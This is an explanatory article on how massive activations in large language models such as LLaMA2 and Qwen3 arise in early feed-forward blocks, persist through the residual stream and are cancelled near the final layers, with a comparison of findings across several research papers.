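# How massive activations in large language models were traced to early feed-forward blocks

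## What is a massive activation?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and changes those lists step by step. Most of the numbers are small, but in most of these models a handful are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, and they appear at the same few places in the list whatever the text is about. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these numbers in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and documented them across many models. Timkey and van Schijndel had already reported values of up to 3,000 near the end of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in 2021.

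Massive activations make it harder to compress models into low-precision numbers. They also interest researchers who study the insides of models, because their origin can be traced. Several groups, including Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace them to the feed-forward block of one early layer, from which they pass through later layers almost unchanged. Understanding that work requires some knowledge of the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

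### Inside a transformer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Many models also place a special start token (BOS, for "beginning of sequence") before every text. Without one, the first token comes from the text itself. An embedding table then gives each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. LLaMA2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023 and a standard example in this literature, uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each position in the list is a dimension (many papers say "channel" or "feature"), and the value at one position for one token is an activation.

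These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B. A layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it on. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is a token's vector on entering layer $\ell$, then

$$\hat{h}_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{RMSNorm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

$$h_\ell = \hat{h}_\ell + \text{FFN}(\text{RMSNorm}(\hat{h}_\ell))$$

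The vector $h_\ell$ is the token's hidden state after layer $\ell$, and the running sum that leads from one hidden state to the next is the residual stream. Since each block only adds to this sum, a large number that one block writes into dimension 2533 stays there until a later block adds roughly its negative. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) writes any hidden state as the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. To find which block a large value came from, one can therefore inspect the terms of the sum.

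The attention block moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The block then uses the weights to sum the values and multiplies the result by another matrix to produce its output. It does this in many parallel "heads". A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. They are often the same tokens that carry massive activations.

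The feed-forward block (also MLP or FFN) works on each token separately. In LLaMA and many later models it follows a gated design known as SwiGLU, with three weight matrices:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the normalized hidden state. The gate projection and the up projection each map it to a wider vector, with 11,008 entries in LLaMA2-7B. The function $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ then acts on each entry of the gate vector. It barely changes large positive numbers and brings large negative ones close to zero, so 5 becomes 4.97 and −5 becomes −0.03. The symbol $\odot$ means that the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry. Their product is the intermediate state, which the down projection maps back to 4,096 numbers to be added to the residual stream. Each column of the down projection corresponds to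 one entry of the intermediate state and each row to one dimension of the hidden state, so each weight links one intermediate entry to one hidden-state dimension.

That leaves RMSNorm, which rescales a hidden state before a block works on it. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper form of an older method:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_j = \frac{g_j\, x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

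The denominator is the root mean square of the $d$ entries, a measure of their typical size, plus a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. The factor $g_j$ is a learned weight for dimension $j$. Some papers, including that of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, omit $g$ because the next matrix can absorb it. Doubling every entry of a hidden state leaves the output unchanged, so a block receives the proportions between the entries but no information about their overall size.

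When one or two entries are enormous, RMSNorm shrinks all the others to nearly zero. For example, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers might have magnitudes of 2622 and 1547 on two dimensions and about 0.2 on all the others. Its root mean square is about 48. Leaving the learned weights aside, normalization turns the two large entries into roughly 55 and 33 and the others into about 0.004. The normalized vector has lost almost everything that distinguished this token from another. Sun, Chen and colleagues observed this at layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B, where the normalized vectors of the affected tokens had two distinct non-zero elements and little else. RMSNorm works on a copy and leaves the residual stream unchanged, so values in the thousands can persist in a model that normalizes before every block.

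### The definition and an example

Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and roughly 1,000 times or more the median magnitude of its hidden state. By "hidden state" they mean the whole table of tokens and dimensions at one depth, so the median is taken over all the tokens in the text, not just the one with the massive activation. Magnitude ignores sign, so a massive activation can be negative, as the second-largest one in LLaMA2-7B is.

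In LLaMA2-7B, the hidden states of a short sentence contain about 40,000 values, or roughly ten tokens of 4,096 numbers each. At most four of these values are massive. The four largest measured magnitudes are 2622, 1547, 802 and 477, while the median is 0.2. Massive activations in this model always occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and on at most two tokens (the first one and the first full stop or line break). Both tokens may carry the same pair of values at different strengths, since 2622 is 1.69 times 1547 and 802 is 1.68 times 477.

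Two other models in the same paper also have massive activations, but on different dimensions. One is Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer.

| Model | Dimensions | Largest magnitudes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | 2622, 1547, 802, 477, 157 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | 1264, 781, 51 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | 7100, 5296, 1015, 468, 303 | 0.3 |

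The boundary is clear in LLaMA2-13B, where no value lies between 781 and 51. It is less clear in LLaMA2-7B, where the fifth-largest value, 157, is also above 100 and is nearly 800 times the median, which is arguably "around" 1,000. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe their definition as loose.

Defining a massive activation as a value above 100 and about 1,000 times the median works badly for small models. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, studied Pythia, a family of nine open models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. In the smallest, a few values still spike sharply, but they stay well below 100 and reach only 83 times the median. In the largest, the ratio is about 3,200. The researchers therefore dropped the thresholds and tracked the ratio of the largest value to the median. Mao, Chen and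 colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, use a different test for the output of a feed-forward block, where a value must be above 100 and more than ten times the median. The thresholds of 100 and 1,000 have no special mathematical significance, but they are a practical way to pick out values that, in large models, are mostly far larger than the rest.

In a given trained model, the affected dimensions stay the same from one text to the next. The number 2533 has no meaning of its own. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that the affected dimensions differ between training runs that start from different random seeds, and that they settle early in each run. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the dimensions and tokens where massive activations appear "spike channels" and "spike tokens". A spike channel can also be called a "spike dimension".

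### How they differ from outlier features

Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues described earlier in *LLM.int8()* (2022). They were trying to run large models with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers and found that large values in a few dimensions ruined the precision of everything else. They called a dimension an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model processing a 2,048-token text, they counted about 150,000 outlier values, concentrated in only six dimensions and present at around 75% of the token positions.

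The activations at a given depth can be arranged in a table with a row for each token and a column for each dimension. An outlier feature is a column with large values in many rows, while a massive activation is a single cell. Massive activations are also larger, since Dettmers and colleagues count a value of 6 as an outlier. Dettmers and colleagues measured the inputs to the attention projections and to the first matrix of the feed-forward block, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the residual sum after each layer.

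Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether massive activations and outlier features occur in the same dimensions. They applied the 2022 criteria for outlier features to both LLaMA2 models and required a dimension to pass on more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none was a massive dimension. This follows partly from the definitions, because an outlier feature must be large on at least 6% of tokens, or about 246 in a text of 4,096, and two massive values are too few to meet that threshold. But the same dimension could have been moderately large on hundreds of ordinary tokens and enormous on one or two. The test rules this out for both models, so their massive activations are not just the peaks of outlier features.

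### Ways of finding a source

Researchers have used three kinds of evidence to work out where massive activations come from, and they support different conclusions.

The most direct method is to track the values from layer to layer. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran models on 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each and plotted the three largest magnitudes and the median after every layer. Such a plot shows at which layer the values appear and whether they build up gradually or arrive all at once. It cannot separate the attention block from the feed-forward block, because it has only one point per layer. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) recorded several states within each of the early layers: the incoming hidden state, its normalized copy, the attention output, the sum after attention, the normalized copy of that sum, the intermediate state inside the feed-forward block, and the feed-forward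 output. Because the residual stream is a sum, records like these identify which block added the large number. They don't show why it did so, since an earlier block may have changed the token in some inconspicuous way that set off the jump. They also don't show whether the rest of the model uses the values.

Ablation tests whether a model depends on one of its parts. The researcher removes or overwrites the part while the model runs and observes what changes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, survey the many ways of doing this and find that seemingly minor choices, such as the value used to overwrite the part, can change the result a great deal.

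The simplest option is to overwrite the massive activations with zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues run a model up to the hidden state where they first appear, make the change there, and let the remaining layers continue as normal. If the model's predictions get worse, later computation relied on something about those values. It is harder to tell what it relied on, because zero is not a neutral setting. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the general point that there is no reason to expect zero to be a baseline for a model's components. In this case, while the massive activations are present, RMSNorm shrinks every other entry of the token's vector almost to nothing. Once they are zero, RMSNorm scales those entries up to ordinary size, and the next block receives a vector unlike anything it normally gets for that token. The damage may come partly from the missing values and partly from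 the change in the others.

A researcher can also overwrite a value with its mean over many texts. Miller and colleagues explain that this deletes information that varies from text to text and keeps whatever is constant. The mean of a massive activation is also massive. For the largest one in LLaMA2-7B, it is about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141 across 100 texts. Overwriting with the mean therefore leaves the massive activation in place and tests only whether its small variations matter. If the model works as well as before, the exact value on a given text was unimportant, but the model may still need a massive value there.

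Other replacements include random noise, the value from a different text, and a constant that minimizes the model's error. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that nearly any intervention on an internal component produces a combination of values that would practically never occur in normal use. Controls help somewhat with this problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues also set an equal number of activations of about median size to zero, to see whether zeroing that many activations does harm by itself.

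Researchers can delete a component to test whether it helps cause the massive activations. They can zero a block's whole output or only certain weights in it. Oh and colleagues zeroed the rows of the gate and up projections that feed the largest entries of the intermediate state, then separately kept those rows and zeroed all the others. If the massive activations vanish after a deletion, the component was necessary for them in that model, but it may not have written them. Deleting an earlier block that only prepares the token could have the same effect. Removing a feed-forward block also removes the ordinary values it writes, so worse predictions afterward can't be attributed to the loss of massive activations alone.

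The remaining kind of evidence is in the weights, which a researcher can read without running the model. The researcher looks for unusually large entries in the three projections and works out which dimensions they feed. This can explain how a block is able to produce a huge number on dimension 2533 and only a small one on its neighbours. The weights show what the block would do with a suitable input, but finding out whether real tokens ever supply one requires running the model and recording the block's inputs.

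### Layer 2, block 1 and block 4

Authors number the depth of a model in three ways, which makes results harder to compare across papers. Sun, Chen and colleagues count layers from 1, as do Oh and colleagues. Mao and colleagues count layers from 0 and call a whole layer a "block". Sun, Canziani and colleagues count attention blocks and feed-forward blocks separately, starting from 1, so LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, has 64 blocks. The odd-numbered blocks are attention and the even-numbered blocks are feed-forward.

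To convert, take a layer number $\ell$ that counts from 1. Counting from 0 makes it $\ell - 1$. In the separate count its attention block is number $2\ell - 1$ and its feed-forward block number $2\ell$. For the layer where massive activations first appear, this gives:

| Model | Layers from 1 | Layers from 0 | Blocks counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | layer 2 | layer or block 1 | block 4 |
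| LLaMA2-13B | layer 4 | layer 3 | block 8 |

The weIndices confirm that these labels refer to the same place. For LLaMA2-7B, Oh and colleagues list entries 7890 and 10411 as the two largest in the intermediate state of layer 2, and Mao and colleagues name the same two entries in what they call block 1. Apple's index of "super weights", single weights on which a model depends unusually heavily, also counts from 0. For LLaMA2-7B, it lists a down-projection weight in layer 1, at row 2533 and column 7890. The column matches one of the two entries above, and the row is one of the model's two massive dimensions.

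Shi and colleagues call the layer where massive activations emerge the "Massive Emergence Layer", or emergence layer for short. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call its feed-forward block a "step-up block", while Mao and colleagues call it the "spike FFN". The emergence layer of LLaMA2-7B is layer 2, counting from 1.

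## In which layer do massive activations appear, and how suddenly?

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in layer 2 and stay almost the same size until layer 30 of 32. Sun, Chen and colleagues found this by plotting the three largest activation magnitudes and the median after every layer, averaged over 100 texts from RedPajama, an open collection of training text.

The median is included for comparison because it would rise if all the values in the hidden state grew from one layer to the next. In LLaMA2-7B, it remains a tiny fraction of the largest value.

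The curve for LLaMA2-7B, averaged over many texts, jumps at layer 2, so massive activations must appear at nearly the same layer in all the texts. If they appeared at layer 2 in some texts and at layer 6 in others, the averaged curve would climb in stages, even if each individual jump was sudden. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found that, across most of the middle layers, each of the three largest values stays on the same token and dimension. A flat line alone would not show this, because the method picks the three largest values afresh at each layer.

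In LLaMA2-13B the jump also happens within a single layer, layer 4. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations don't build up over many layers. They made the same plot for models from the Mistral, MPT, Falcon, OPT and GPT-2 families and found the same general shape, with an early rise, a long flat stretch and a fall at the end.

The kind of text doesn't seem to affect which layer massive activations appear in. Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, commonsense questions, math problems, logic problems and passages to continue, ranging from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. For each input, they tracked the L2 norm of the first token's vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The norm jumped at layer 7 every time.

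### Why the values persist

The flat stretch in these plots could mean that later blocks write almost nothing to the spike dimensions, or that they write large values that cancel one another. A plot of the running sum looks the same in both cases.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues plotted each block's own output beside the running sum. They found that one or two early blocks write extreme values to the spike dimensions, and that the middle blocks write very little there. Before those early blocks, the values on spike tokens are about as large as those on other tokens.

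One write can last so long because, as explained earlier, a hidden state is a running sum. Let $e$ be a token's embedding, and let $a_k$ and $f_k$ be the outputs of the attention block and the feed-forward block in layer $k$. The hidden state after layer $\ell$ is then

$$h_\ell = e + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(a_k + f_k\right)$$

The equation holds for each dimension separately. On a spike dimension of LLaMA2-7B, the term $f_2$ is in the thousands and the other early terms are small, so the large value lasts as long as the later terms stay small.

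According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the later contributions to spike dimensions are typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the massive activations. Whether that is small enough to keep the line flat depends on their signs. In LLaMA2-7B, 57 blocks lie between the block that writes the massive activations and the one that removes them. Suppose the massive activation is 2,600 and each of these blocks contributes a value a hundred times smaller, or 26. If all the contributions had the same sign, they would total nearly 1,500, and the line would not be flat. If the signs were random, the typical total would be about $26 \times \sqrt{57}$, or roughly 200, which is about 8% of the massive activation. If the contributions were a thousand times smaller than the massive activation, the totals would be about 150 with matching signs and 20 with random signs. The line can therefore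 stay flat only if most of the later contributions are near the small end of the range or partly cancel one another.

Mao and colleagues plotted how much the three largest activation values change from each layer to the next in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. The plot shows one sharp jump at layer 2, then changes close to zero until the late layers.

### How the values disappear

A massive activation disappears only when later blocks add roughly its negative. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found blocks that do this near the end of every model they examined and named them "step-down blocks". In LLaMA2-7B, the step-down block is the feed-forward block of layer 31, which is consistent with Sun, Chen and colleagues' finding that the activation stays roughly constant up to layer 30.

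Some models spread the cancellation over several blocks. In LLaMA2-13B, it happens in the feed-forward block of layer 39 and the attention block of layer 40. In Qwen2.5-14B, it happens in four blocks between layers 45 and 48. In Qwen3-14B, it happens only in the attention block of the last layer.

*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) reports early and late values for five models. The last column here gives their sum for each model, which shows how completely they cancel.

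| Model | Dimension | Early value | Late values | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 788 | −300.5 | 299.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1384 | −274.8 | 273.5 | −1.3 |
| GPT-2 | 1591 | −449.8 | 169.9 and 277.1 | −2.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4743 | −1,211 | 414.8 and 824 | 27.8 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100 | −708 | 288.3 and 477 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 458 | −9,057 | 9,178 and 2,688 | 2,809 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the early and late values match to within half a percent. They cancel less exactly in Llama-3.2-3B, the fifth model, leaving about −79 on one dimension and −41 on the other.

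Qwen2.5-7B is an apparent exception, with late values that overshoot by about 2,800. The early figure may cover only one of the model's two early writes, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in layers 4 and 5. If so, a second write of about −2,800 would balance the sum. Raman and colleagues mention that Qwen has several early layers with high values but don't list them separately.

After the last layer, the hidden state passes through one more RMSNorm before the model computes its predictions. If a massive activation remained, this normalization would shrink the token's other values almost to zero, so the cancellation restores them to a usable size. The cancellation probably also explains why massive activations arise again on the first token in the last two layers, which Shi and colleagues noticed but did not explain, because a block that cancels a value of −9,000 must itself produce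 an output in the thousands.

### Cutting the residual connection

The residual connection adds a block's input to its output, which creates a running sum across blocks. Without it, each block passes on only what it has just computed. If massive activations reach later blocks only as terms in that sum, removing the connection should stop them from carrying over.

Raman and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters. The intact LLaMA model has massive activations at layer 25. After the change, they are gone from that layer, but layers 4 and 39 still produce them, on the same token and dimension and with opposite signs. The researchers call massive activations "true" in a layer that produces them and "fake" in a layer they only pass through. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues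 (2026) similarly report that without residual connections, massive activations still emerge in early layers but largely stop propagating.

The test is crude because removing every residual connection changes the input to almost every block, so the later layers work on vectors unlike any they received in training. It's also unclear what Raman and colleagues removed. Their text describes removing the connections throughout the model, while their captions describe removing only the massive activations that the connections carry. If they removed only the massive activations, the absence of these activations in the middle layers would follow almost directly from the removal itself. The plots of block outputs are better evidence for the running-sum explanation because they come from an unmodified model.

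Surprisingly, layer 39 still writes its opposite-signed value when no massive activation arrives from the middle layers. This suggests that the write depends on something else about the token, but the experiment disrupts the model too much to settle the question.

### Emergence layers in different models

The next table gives the layer where massive activations first appear, counting layers from 1. Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Ministral come from the French company Mistral, Phi-3 from Microsoft, and Qwen and QwQ from Alibaba. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its larger model. The table omits Google's Gemma-2 because its values rise gradually, without a comparable jump.

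| Model | Emergence layer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | Sun, Chen and colleagues; Sun, Canziani and colleagues; Oh and colleagues; Mao and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4 | Sun, Chen and colleagues; Sun, Canziani and colleagues; Oh and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-70B | 9 | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | Oh and colleagues |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 | Oh and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | Oh and colleagues |
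| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 (7 in the Instruct version) | Shi and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | Mao and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | Mao and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | Sun, Chen and colleagues; Oh and colleagues; Shi and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | Oh and colleagues |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | Mao and colleagues |
| Phi-3-mini | 3 | Oh and colleagues |
| Phi-3-mini | 2 | Shi and colleagues |
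| Phi-3-medium | 6 | Oh and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | Mao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4, with a second write in 5 | Sun, Canziani and colleagues; Shi and colleagues (4 only) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 | Sun, Canziani and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 5 | Shi and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | Mao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7 | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | Sun, Canziani and colleagues; Shi and colleagues |
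| Qwen3-14B | 7 | Sun, Canziani and colleagues |

The emergence layer is early in every model, but its relative depth varies. In the Llama 3 family it comes later as the models get deeper, from layer 2 of 32 to layer 4 of 80 and layer 6 of 126. In Qwen3 it is layer 7 whether the model has 36 layers or 40. Further training seems to leave it in place. Oh and colleagues compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions and found the same emergence layer in each pair, with depth profiles of almost identical shape. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba built from Qwen2.5-32B, has the same emergence layer as that model's instruction-tuned version.

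The figure for LLaMA2-70B is less certain than the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues list the model with 60 layers and 6,656 dimensions, but Meta's model has 80 and 8,192. Either the list contains an error or the measurement came from a different model.

### Where the measurements disagree

Massive activations first appear later than the first layer in at least two of the models that Raman and colleagues measured. In Llama-3.2-3B, the largest magnitude entering layer 2 is about 16, and that layer's feed-forward block produces magnitudes of up to 328. Their plots for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model show the early massive activations at layer 4. They write that massive activations first appear in the first layer of every model they studied, but this is probably loose wording, because elsewhere they refer to "the initial layers".

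The two groups disagree by only one layer on Phi-3-mini, and this may be because they measured different quantities. Oh and colleagues looked for the largest entries in the intermediate state while the model processed the start token, whereas Shi and colleagues looked for a jump in the norm of the token's whole vector. In most models the two methods should give the same layer. But Oh and colleagues report that Phi-3 has a few additional amplifications after the main one, and in a model that grows in several steps, the first visible jump and the largest intermediate state could fall in different layers. Confusing counting from 0 with counting from 1 would also produce a one-layer difference. Shi and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B match those of other groups, which shows that they count from 1 for these models.

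The results for Llama-3.1-8B are harder to explain. Shi and colleagues place the emergence layer at 6 in the base model and 7 in the Instruct version. But Oh and colleagues report layer 2 for its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, and Mao and colleagues report the same layer for DeepSeek's version of Llama-3.1-8B. Mao and colleagues also trace the massive activations in DeepSeek's model to columns 2427 and 198 of the down projection, which are the top two entries that Oh and colleagues list for Llama-3-8B.

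The start token can't account for the difference. Oh and colleagues used one, but Mao and colleagues still found layer 2 when they fed their models random tokens without it. Shi and colleagues measured the norm of the whole vector, but that doesn't explain much either, because massive activations dominate the norm wherever they are present. The first token of Llama-3.1-8B has values of −300.5 and −274.8 on its two largest dimensions, so its norm is at least 407, and nearly all of that should arrive in the same layer as the massive activations. A second jump of similar proportions at layer 6 would leave values far above 300, and the late blocks would then have to cancel much more than the 299.8 and 273.5 that Raman and colleagues measured.

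A more likely cause is which point on the curve is reported. Shi and colleagues introduce the emergence layer as the layer where the token's values suddenly grow by a factor of several hundred, but they also describe it as the layer where the norm reaches its maximum. These are the same layer in Qwen3, but they note that the norm keeps rising after the emergence layer in Llama-3.1 and Mistral. A search for the maximum could therefore end up several layers too late. If the curve is rising slowly or nearly flat, a tiny difference could also shift the maximum by a layer, which would explain why the base model and its Instruct version get different numbers. This explanation is incomplete, though, because Shi and colleagues place Mistral-7B at layer 2, as everyone else does. For Llama-3.1-8B, layer 2 has much better support than layer 6 or 7.

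## Does attention or the feed-forward block produce them?

In an unmodified model, the feed-forward block of the emergence layer produces the massive activations, as every group that has looked inside that layer has concluded. The groups differ over how much the neighbouring parts contribute. Attention and normalization both change the feed-forward block's input, and in at least one model large values still appear for a while after researchers delete the block.

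### The first attribution

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) pointed to early feed-forward blocks while investigating a different question, in the same month that Sun, Chen and colleagues named massive activations. After the last layer, a model multiplies each hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every entry in its vocabulary. Some directions in the hidden state strongly affect these scores, while others barely affect them. Cancedda called the 5% of directions with the weakest effect "dark" and suspected that models might use them to pass information between layers without disturbing the next prediction.

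The dark directions turned out to matter mainly for attention sinks. Cancedda plotted the norm of the start token's vector after every layer of LLaMA2-13B, and the norm of what each feed-forward and attention block added to it. The feed-forward block of layer 4 adds a vector of very large norm, almost all of it in the dark directions. This vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers, where feed-forward and attention blocks together erase it. In LLaMA2-7B, the block that adds this vector is in layer 2. In LLaMA2-70B, the vector forms in two steps, in layers 3 and 9.

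Cancedda measured whole vectors rather than single dimensions, so the paper doesn't describe massive activations as such, but the event is clearly the same. The two largest values on the first token of LLaMA2-13B, 1264 and 781, alone give its vector a norm of at least 1,486, and the layers match those in the table of emergence layers. Gu, Pang and colleagues also treat the two findings as one phenomenon in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). Sun, Chen and colleagues' figure of layer 9 for the 70B model looked doubtful because they listed the wrong size for that model. Cancedda lists the correct size, and the 70B result lends some support to their figure.

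Cancedda also removed some directions from the output of each feed-forward block, one block at a time, and measured how much worse the model predicted 405 short English texts. In LLaMA2-13B, filtering the blocks of layers 1 and 4 worsened predictions far more than filtering any other block. For layer 4, predictions stayed poor until the filter let the darkest 5% of directions through. The layer 1 block, by contrast, writes mostly into directions that do affect the vocabulary scores.

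All of this concerns one family of models, and Cancedda warned that others might produce attention sinks differently or not need them.

### A trace through one layer

Oh and colleagues examined each intermediate state of the start token in the first three layers of Llama-3-8B. The massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2's feed-forward block. They are absent from the hidden state that enters the layer, its normalized copy, and the attention output computed from that copy. They are also absent from the sum of the attention output and the residual stream, and from the normalized copy of that sum. They reach the hidden state after layer 2 only because the model adds the feed-forward output to the sum.

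The researchers then looked inside the feed-forward block by plotting the three largest entries of its intermediate state in every layer. The jump had already happened there, one step before the down projection. These entries are not yet massive activations in the usual sense. The intermediate state is longer than the hidden state and numbered separately, so its largest entry in this model, entry 2427, does not correspond to dimension 2427 of the hidden state. The down projection turns a few huge intermediate entries into huge values on the spike dimensions.

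Oh and colleagues found the same order of events in LLaMA2, Mistral, Mixtral and Phi-3. In Mixtral, they could narrow the source further. In each layer, a small component called a router selects two of eight feed-forward blocks, or experts, for each token and sets the weight of each. In layer 2, the router gives nearly all the weight for the start token to a single expert.

Raman and colleagues independently found the same thing. They fed Llama-3.2-3B one passage from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the magnitudes they published for the two largest values at every step of layer 2.

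| State in layer 2 | Largest | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state entering the layer | 15.93 | 10.58 |
| Normalized copy for attention | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| Sum after attention | 16.03 | 10.01 |
| Normalized copy for the feed-forward block | 4.19 | 3.87 |
| Gate projection after SiLU | 13.67 | 8.50 |
| Up projection | 36.50 | 8.92 |
| Intermediate state | 499.25 | 37.09 |
| Feed-forward output | 328.25 | 303.25 |

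The attention block barely changes the largest magnitude, which is 15.93 before it and 16.03 after it. The jump comes when the feed-forward block multiplies the gate vector by the up vector. The largest values by magnitude are 13.67 in one vector and −36.5 in the other. The negative value must belong to the up vector, because the gate vector comes from SiLU, which never returns less than about −0.28. The product of the two values is about −499, which matches the largest entry of the intermediate state. Neither value would count as massive, but they fall on the same entry. The second-largest values of the two vectors evidently don't, since their product would be about 76 and the second-largest intermediate entry is only 37.

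GPT-2's feed-forward block has no gate. In that model, Raman and colleagues found that massive values first appear just after the block's activation function. They therefore arise in the intermediate state, just before the block's last matrix, in both gated and ungated designs.

The same researchers then removed the 499 from the intermediate state and left the rest of the block unchanged. The largest value in the block's output fell from 328 to 24, so a single intermediate entry out of thousands accounts for nearly all of the spike on this text.

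### What normalization adds

Shi and colleagues attribute massive activations partly to the RMSNorm just before the feed-forward block. They compared the first token with all the others in Qwen3-4B, where the emergence layer is layer 7.

Without its learned weights, RMSNorm would give every token a vector of the same norm. Any difference in norm after this step must therefore come from the learned weights, which enlarge some dimensions and shrink others. A token's vector has a larger norm if its largest entries lie on dimensions with large weights. Shi and colleagues measured the norms after RMSNorm and found that the first token's norm is about the same as the other tokens' in the layers before layer 7, but much larger in layer 7.

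They used two more measures to check that the learned weights caused this. The first is the share of a vector's squared magnitude that lies on the dimensions with the largest weights. In layer 7, this share is much higher for the first token than for the average of the other tokens. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They used it to compare how a vector's squared magnitude and the squared weights are spread over the dimensions, and the first token's distribution is closer to that of the weights. Multiplying by the weights shifts every token's output somewhat toward the heavily weighted dimensions, but comparing tokens removes this shared effect.

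For the feed-forward block itself, Shi and colleagues measured how concentrated a vector is. They took each entry's share of the total squared magnitude, squared the shares and added them up:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}\right)^2$$

The result is 1 if a single entry holds all the magnitude and $1/d$ if all $d$ entries are equally large. They computed it after the gate, up and down projections in every layer. Layer 7 is the only layer where the gap between the first token and the others reaches its maximum after all three projections. It is also where the block enlarges the first token by the largest factor.

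In these measurements, RMSNorm passes on a somewhat enlarged first token, and the feed-forward block then enlarges it far more. The initial enlargement has a disproportionate effect because the block multiplies two projections of the same input, so its output can grow roughly with the square of the input.

It's less clear how widely the RMSNorm stage applies beyond Qwen3. Shi and colleagues note that RMSNorm's output behaves differently in Llama-3.1. Other groups' measurements of the block's input also vary. In Llama-3.2-1B, Mao and colleagues found one entry of 8.8 on the first token, with every other entry below 2. The block turned this input into values of about 400. But in Llama-3.2-3B, the two largest input values are 4.19 and 3.87, so no single entry stands out.

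Shi and colleagues conclude that RMSNorm and the feed-forward block "jointly contribute" to the massive activations. This is consistent with the finding that the feed-forward block writes them, because this RMSNorm feeds only that block and can affect the residual stream only through the block's output. The gate and up projections could also absorb its learned weights. Whether RMSNorm is a separate cause or the first step of the feed-forward block depends on where one draws the block's boundary.

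### Deleting the parts

Shi and colleagues also removed the RMSNorm and the feed-forward block from layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, one at a time. Without the RMSNorm, the massive activation was still present throughout the network but much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still emerged on the first token in the intermediate layers, then gradually faded in deeper ones.

The RMSNorm result supports the idea that normalization affects the size of the massive activation but doesn't create it. However, removing RMSNorm takes away both the learned weights and the rescaling to a standard size, so the test can't separate their effects. If the block's output grows with the square of its input, an input one-third as large is enough to make the output one-ninth as large, whatever made the input smaller. The result may also not carry over to other models. In Llama-3.2-3B, normalization shrinks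 the largest entry from 16 to 4, so removing it would probably make the block's input larger.

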